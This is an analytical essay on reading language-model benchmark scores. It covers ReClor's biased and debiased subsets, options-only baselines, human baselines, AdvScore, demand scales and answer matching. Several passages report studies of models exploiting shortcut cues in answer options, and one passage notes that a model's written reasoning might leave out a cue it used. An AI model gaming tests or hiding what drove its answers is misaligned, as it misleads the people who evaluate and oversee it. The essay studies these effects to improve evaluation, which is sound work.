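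| Model | April 2025 test | Older questions |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 100% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 98.7% | 97.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1% | 98.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 92.2% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 55.8% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 53.2% | 63.2% |

If the models had relied heavily on memory, they should have scored clearly higher on the old questions than on the new test. The six large models averaged 97.2% on the old questions and 97.4% on the new test. One question on the new test is worth 1.3 points, so a small benefit from memory could go unnoticed, but a large one is unlikely.

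Two of these models also appear in Cheng and colleagues' ReClor results. QwQ-32B scored 92.2% on both ReClor and the new LSAT, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 96.0% on ReClor and 98.7% on the new LSAT. They may have memorized some ReClor questions, but they can score this well on questions of this kind without memorizing them.

Ku didn't divide the LSAT questions into biased and debiased parts or test the models on the options alone, so the results can't show how often a cue helped. They do limit how large a gap could be. If 56% of the 77 questions belonged in a HARD subset, as in ReClor, that subset would have about 43 questions. GPT-5 made only one mistake on the whole test, so it must have got at least 42 of them right.

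Ku ruled out one possible cue, the position of the right answer, by showing that shuffling the options made no significant difference to any model's accuracy. But shuffling doesn't change the length or wording of the options, which were the cues Yu and colleagues found in ReClor.

Ku could switch off the written reasoning, or chain of thought, for two of the models. On the new test, GPT-5 fell from 98.7% to 93.5% and Claude Opus 4 from 98.7% to 90.9%. That is only four more mistakes for GPT-5 and six more for Claude Opus 4, but both models also did significantly worse on the older questions, GPT-5 by 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4 by 2.5. On those older questions, Claude Opus 4 lost 3.9 points in logical reasoning but only 0.2 in reading comprehension.

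A model doesn't need a long chain of thought to choose the longest option. The drops therefore suggest the models were working through at least some of the arguments. But even without the chain of thought, they got more than 90% right.

The two small models show that writing out a chain of thought isn't enough. Their developers trained them to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, and they write theirs in the same format. One question depends on an unstated link between playing cards and paper money. DeepSeek-R1 found the link, but the 7B model chose an irrelevant option about whether playing cards were available in Massachusetts before 1690.

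An EASY and HARD split would be more informative for these small models than for GPT-5. The small models miss over 40% of the new questions, so their accuracy could differ widely between the two subsets if they use cues.

### The 2020 finding in papers from 2026

Some researchers still describe ReClor as they did when models did poorly on it. In *Thomson*, an August 2026 report on a Thomson Reuters language model, Chen, Parker and colleagues write that state-of-the-art models still struggle on ReClor. In November, Cheng and colleagues repeated in an appendix that models score near random on HARD, although their own results include Gemini 3 Pro's 96.9%. They also call the HARD questions particularly challenging, but GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro both did slightly better on them than on EASY.

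These statements closely follow the abstract of the original ReClor paper, which was too pessimistic about the strongest models even in 2020.

### Can strong models still use shortcuts?

A stronger model may need shortcuts less but be better at finding them. Two studies from 2025 tested this by giving reasoning models the answer options without the question.

Balepur and colleagues compared how models score when they answer directly and when they reason first. The table shows some of their options-only scores on the science test ARC and on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Chance is 25% on both.

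| Model | ARC, direct | ARC, reasoning | MMLU, direct | MMLU, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4% | 52.9% | 42.6% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1% | 51.8% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1% | 53.5% | 46.5% | 45.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3% | 44.4% | 39.7% | 38.9% |
| Command R | 45.3% | 44.4% | 38.8% | 40.4% |

Reasoning usually added only a few points, and making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer helped only slightly. So most of what these models get from the options doesn't depend on a long chain of thought.

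Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks. When given only the answer options, the weakest reasoning model did better than the strongest non-reasoning model. The best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 13 points above chance. This doesn't conflict with the small gains from reasoning that Balepur and colleagues found, because reasoning models also differ from the others in their training.

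Balepur and colleagues sorted the written reasoning of three models by strategy to separate the use of accidental cues from attempts to work out the missing question. On ARC, answers that used shallow cues were significantly more likely to be wrong. On MMLU, when a model guessed at the missing question, its guess matched the real question in meaning 77% of the time if it then answered correctly and 13% of the time if it answered wrongly. The results on ARC were similar.

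The models use shallow cues, but these don't seem to be the main reason for their success. The models also don't seem to have simply recited questions from memory, since none of their guesses matched a question word for word.

Balepur and colleagues checked how far the written reasoning could be trusted by altering the options in 42 questions, for example by duplicating the right option or replacing it with "banana". The models always either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration. This is reassuring for obvious changes, but a model could still respond to a slight difference in length between options without mentioning it.

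Even with the complete question, the models' reasoning contained some shallow cues, such as a remark that the answer was a "textbook example". These usually came after the model had solved the problem.

Raman and colleagues also measured how much the options help a model that can see the question. OpenAI's o3 got 77.3% right when it had to answer without options, while nearly all the reasoning models got over 90% when they could choose from options. Lucky guesses can't explain the whole difference, because with four options, guessing at random on every question it missed would raise o3's score only to about 83%.

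Raman and colleagues call this exploitation, but some of it is good practice. A student who gets 41 and finds only 40 and 60 among the options is right to check the calculation. Whether this counts as a shortcut depends on whether the test is meant to measure finding an answer or recognizing one. Many ReClor questions make no sense without their options, since they ask which of several statements most weakens an argument. Raman and colleagues left questions like these out of the comparison, so their result doesn't apply directly to ReClor.

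They also tried replacing one option in each question with a statement that no other option is correct. This more than halved the reasoning models' advantage over the other models in the options-only test. The reasoning models chose the new option 56% of the time, though it was right only 25% of the time, apparently because they treated the question as a trick. Some of the drop therefore came from choosing the new option too often rather than from the loss of useful cues.

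Harder wrong options don't solve the problem either. MMLU-Pro is a version of MMLU with ten options per question, and its makers removed questions that most models found easy. To compare the two tests, Raman and colleagues rescaled the options-only scores so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

rescaled score = (k × accuracy − 1) / (k − 1)

where k is the number of options. An accuracy of 32.5% with four options and one of 19% with ten both become 0.1. On this scale, reasoning models got more out of the options in MMLU-Pro than non-reasoning models got out of those in MMLU.

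Shortcuts probably matter most on tests that are too hard for the model. Balepur and colleagues also used SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. When GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R answered directly, they did about as well without the question as with it. The question helped them noticeably more when they reasoned first. A model can therefore have almost no gap on ReClor, where it solves nearly everything, and still get much of its score on a harder test from the answer options alone.

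## How should a benchmark score be read?

The best model in the original ReClor experiments, RoBERTa-large trained first on RACE, scored 65.1% on the full test, and the ten graduate students scored 63.0%. Judged by these two scores alone, the model and the students seem about equally good at the questions.

But the model's score is an average over two very different parts. EASY makes up 44% of the test and HARD the other 56%, so

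0.44 × 78.9% + 0.56 × 54.3% = 65.1%

The students outscored the model on HARD, 67.2% to 54.3%, but the model outscored the students on EASY, 78.9% to 57.1%. The overall scores were close only because the test happened to contain a mix of HARD and EASY questions that made these gaps nearly cancel out.

Now imagine a test with the same two kinds of question in a different mix. If a share b of the questions is EASY, the expected scores are

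model = 54.3 + 24.6b

students = 67.2 − 10.1b

| Share of EASY questions | RoBERTa-large, RACE first | Students | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 54.3% | 67.2% | students |
| 20% | 59.2% | 65.2% | students |
| 37% | 63.4% | 63.5% | nobody |
| 44% (ReClor) | 65.1% | 62.8% | model |
| 60% | 69.1% | 61.1% | model |
| 100% | 78.9% | 57.1% | model |

(The students' score in the ReClor row is slightly below 63.0% because only 42 of their 100 questions were EASY.)

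The crossing point of 37% is a rough estimate. It would be about 17% if the students had got five fewer HARD questions right. Their lead on HARD is only about twice its standard error.

The 44% share of giveaway questions came from how exam writers worded their options and the rule Yu and colleagues used to sort the questions, not from a decision about the proper share for a test of reasoning. So before comparing two averages, it helps to check who leads on each part. If the same side leads on both, that side has the higher average with any mix. In Cheng and colleagues' results, Gemini 3 Pro scored 96.1% on EASY and 96.9% on HARD, so it would beat these students with any mix.

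### What the options give away

A score on a multiple-choice test is hard to interpret without a partial-input baseline, and it matters how researchers got the baseline.

Earlier researchers found that models could score up to 70% on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, without seeing the question. They released a cleaned subset, GoldenSwag, on which models did worse when given only the options. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, then trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on the options and answers alone. It scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag, so the cleaned subset was easier for this model to answer without the question.

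The earlier researchers had only prompted their models, so the models had no chance to learn the cues in that dataset. The same difference appears on MMLU-Pro, where Qwen3-4B scored 23% without training and 41% with it.

The table gives more of the trained model's scores. The last column rescales them as Raman and colleagues do, so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1.

| Test | Chance | Options only | Rescaled |
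|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 0.19 |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 0.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 0.34 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 0.46 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 0.66 |

Chandak and colleagues treat the raw scores, which include lucky guesses, as a minimum for the share of questions that a model can solve from the options alone. That minimum is too high. For MMLU, the share is probably closer to 19% than to 39%.

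A model's score of 45% on MMLU-Pro looks much less impressive when compared with the 41% baseline than with the 10% expected from guessing, although the baseline doesn't prove that the model used the cues.

If researchers report a debiased score as well, readers need to know which model did the filtering, since the choice can change the ranking.

Readers also need to know how far people agree with the official answers to the items that remain after filtering, since agreement can be low even before it. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, took 30 items from each of nine tests on subjects such as irony, social situations and moral judgment, and showed them to 117 people. On average, people's answers matched the official ones only 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, they matched 45% of the time, below the 50%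 expected by chance. The official answer for one remark, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art," is "unsupportive", but people rated its supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average.

A model that scored 95% on that test would be very good at predicting the official answers, but that would not show that it understood support better than people do. Agreement on exam questions is probably much higher, because Ying and colleagues deliberately chose subjective tests and had people rate each option on a slider instead of picking one. Still, when people score badly on a test, that is a reason to check the answer key.

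### Who the people were

Many benchmarks have no human score at all. In the review *Measuring what Matters* (2025), 146 entries include a human baseline and 305 don't.

When a benchmark has a human score, people and models were often scored on different sets of questions. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks that includes COPA. Models answered every test question, but on most tasks people answered only 100, which for one task was 3% of the test.

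Workers earned between $3.60 and $23.75 an hour, though pay for one task was not reported. The lowest-paid workers scored 91.7% on their reading task, while the best of the leading models scored 96.4%. Declerck and colleagues suggest that the low pay may explain part of that gap. On most tasks the human score was based on a majority vote, which tends to raise it, but on one it was the average of individual scores. Some of these choices favor people and others favor models, so the published scores can't simply be adjusted up or down.

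Several groups have since proposed standards. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) list what AI developers should report when they test models for dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology. For a human baseline, they ask developers to describe the sample and how it was recruited, the scores, any differences between the human and AI versions of the test, and how participants were encouraged or helped to perform well, including any incentives. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from that spring and found that they departed noticeably from the list.

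The list works just as well for a reasoning test. Here is how the ReClor baseline does:

| Question | ReClor's human baseline |
|---|---|
| How many people and answers? | ten people, ten answers each |
| Who were they? | graduate students at one university |
| How did researchers recruit them? | not stated |
| Did they take the same test as the models? | a random 100 of the 1,000 questions |
| Did they prepare in the same way? | only the models trained on 4,638 ReClor questions |
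| What incentives did they have? | not stated |

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose giving people and AI systems the same tasks, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The people would be a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Researchers would then report the percentage of people that a system beats instead of comparing it with the human average.

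The percentage of people a model outscores can be much more informative than their average score. An average of 63% could mean that everyone scored about 63%, or that half scored 90% and half scored 36%. A model that scored 65.1% would beat nearly everyone in the first case but only half the people in the second. ReClor's data can't distinguish these cases, because a student who answers ten questions can only score in steps of ten points.

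A representative sample isn't always the right one, though. To find out whether a model could replace a law school applicant, researchers should compare it with law school applicants. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, point out that "human level" means little unless it is clear which people it refers to. They propose to measure everything against the population of the world. A question that a share p of all people would answer correctly has the level

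L = −log_B(p)

If B is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that only one in a hundred can answer is at level 2.

Nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of the world's population. Romero and colleagues start from real results, such as those from international school tests, and ask a language model to estimate how everyone else would do, given differences in factors such as age, schooling and language. They checked the method by predicting a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, and the best version made only small errors. But predicting the results of a full sample from a subgroup is a much smaller step than predicting those of all humanity from schoolchildren.

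Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, object to comparing human and model scores at all. Test-makers calibrate human exams on people, and we have evidence about what else students who do well on the LSAT can do. If a model gets the same score, we need separate evidence about what else the model can do, however good the human baseline is.

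### AdvScore

A subset that was hard for the models of 2020 may not be hard now, but it keeps its name. AdvScore, a measure from Sung, Gor and colleagues, in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, rates a dataset by whether people still succeed where models fail. For each question,

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

The margin μ is the probability that a skilled person answers correctly minus the probability that a skilled model does, where "skilled" means above average for the group. The ambiguity term δ measures how much the most skilled people differ in their chances of answering correctly. The last term, κ, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for questions that separate strong test-takers from weak ones. A dataset's AdvScore is the average over its questions, and a positive value means people do better than models.

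Sung and colleagues used item response theory to estimate these quantities from 9,347 human responses and the answers of ten models. They compared four datasets that they or other researchers had designed to be hard for models.

| Dataset | μ | δ | κ | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
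| Bamboogle | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

Bamboogle consists of two-step questions, such as what the capital of the second-largest US state by area is. It was meant to be difficult for models, but by 2024 they outperformed people on it. TrickMe had the highest AdvScore in 2020, but its score then fell sharply. The score for AdvQA, which Sung and colleagues built with trivia experts, fell the least. The newest models in the comparison are from 2024, so AdvQA's score may well be much lower now.

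By a crude version of the margin, the students led RoBERTa-large by 27 points on ReClor's HARD subset but now trail Gemini 3 Pro by 30.

Like the Rasch model, AdvScore gives each question a single difficulty for both people and models, so it is a poor fit for tests like ReClor, where people do better on one subset and models on the other. Researchers would have to fit the EASY and HARD subsets separately, with far more human answers than the 100 that ReClor has.

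### Demand scales

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the demands of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on their 18 scales. They define a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. They calculate this level from questions that don't demand more on any other scale.

Ability in this sense doesn't depend on how many hard questions the test contains. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, got 62% of about 3,800 natural science questions right, and its estimated ability was 4.3. Adding 500 copies of each of the 699 most demanding questions to the test would drop its average score below 40%, but its estimated ability would still be 4.3 because it would do as well as before at each level of demand.

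Differences in the demands of reasoning tests may explain why some studies find that a model reasons well and others find that it reasons badly. According to a summary of *ADeLe* by Microsoft, one of the organizations behind the work, the same model can score above 90% on reasoning tests with low demands and below 15% on tests with high ones.

The ratings also show what a test measures besides its official subject. LSAT questions, for example, place several kinds of demands on the test-taker, so a wrong answer isn't necessarily a failure of logic.

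Zhou and colleagues tested whether the ratings are useful by training a simple classifier to predict from them which questions a model would get right. They measured its success with AUROC, the probability that a question the model got right receives a higher prediction than one it got wrong. An overall average gives every question the same prediction, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing.

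Across 15 models, the average AUROC was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the question text also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, but it fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much lower on new benchmarks.

Microsoft reports about 88% accuracy for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The preprint gives an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama-3.1-405B on familiar tasks, so the 88% is probably AUROC, not the share of correct predictions.

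The scales measure the strongest models less well. OpenAI's o1 already answered 84% of the questions correctly, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few extremely difficult ones. Finding the limits of late-2026 models would take many more of those.

Shortcuts are also a problem for demand ratings, even though guessing is rated separately. GPT-4o rates one question at a time, but a cue like the slightly longer correct options in ReClor only becomes visible across thousands of questions. A benchmark with good demand ratings therefore still needs an options-only baseline.

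### Answer matching

The simplest way to stop a model from using cues in the options is to remove the options. Grading is then harder, because a right answer can take many forms. In answer matching, the model writes its own answer, and a second model compares it with the official one.

Chandak and colleagues tested this on difficult mathematics problems, for which a program can reliably check written answers. They measured each grading method's agreement with the program using Scott's π, which is 1 when two methods always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Answer matching with a very small model as the grader scored 0.97, while multiple choice scored 0.26. In 85% of multiple choice's errors, the tested model got credit for choosing the right option but couldn't produce the right answer without the options.

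A grader needs the official answer to judge answers well. When DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, judged answers, its agreement was 0.72 without the official answer and 0.98 with it.

People graded 800 written answers for each of two tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Recent models used as matchers agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Scores on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20 points without answer options, and the best model tested got about 60%. Some models also changed rank. The method cost no more than multiple choice, since models tend to write longer answers when they have options to consider.

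The fall in scores when answer options are removed isn't all due to shortcuts, since options also help a model catch its own mistakes. Answer matching measures whether a model can produce an answer, which is closer to how most people use these models but is a different skill from recognizing one.

Many questions can't be converted because they are too vague without their options or have several right answers. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of their questions for these reasons, and a larger share of those left were science and mathematics questions. ReClor would probably lose an even larger proportion, since so many of its questions depend on their options. The researchers didn't test whether the matcher would wrongly accept a vague answer or several answers at once.

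### Is the debiased score the true one?

Real tasks contain cues, and using them is often sensible, so a model that relies on cues is not necessarily cheating, and its score on the debiased subset alone should not be taken as its real ability. A birdwatcher who sees a distant bird on a lake is right to think of waterbirds first, and a robot estimating a refrigerator's height does well to start from the usual height. A test without any items that contain useful cues would underestimate how often a model succeeds in practice.

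Relying on a cue is easier to defend if the cue will still be there, and still point to the right answer, when someone uses the model. The refrigerator rule works in most kitchens but fails in a hotel room with a minibar, so a careful test would include some cases like the minibar and report scores on them separately. ReClor's cues, such as the right answer being slightly longer than the other three, are harder to defend because someone who wants to know whether an argument is sound has no answer options to compare.

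A filtered test is also no longer a fair sample of the original questions. Declerck and colleagues warn that adding many items written to defeat a model can overemphasize rare cases and tailor the test to that model's weaknesses. Removing the items a model gets right can have the same effect. It can also change the subject matter. The filters for the video test VSI-Bench, for example, removed most of the medium-difficulty questions about direction. For RoBERTa-large, 65.1% is a better estimate than 54.3% of how it would have done on another thousand questions prepared like ReClor's.

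Both parts of ReClor skew the comparison between models and people. EASY favors the models, which had trained on ReClor's cues, and HARD favors the students, because the sorting removed some of the models' lucky guesses but not the students'. The model's 22-point lead on EASY is therefore probably too large, and the students' 13-point lead on HARD is probably a little too large.

A fairer test would cancel the cues regardless of who gets which question right. Mirrored items like those in Balanced COPA would do this, but neither the COPA nor the ReClor researchers used them in a test set.

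Which score to use depends on the model's job. For a model that helps students with practice exams, the full score is more relevant because the answer options in those exams have the same wording patterns. For a model that looks for flaws in legal arguments, the HARD score is a closer match, although the model still chooses from only four answers, one of which is always right.
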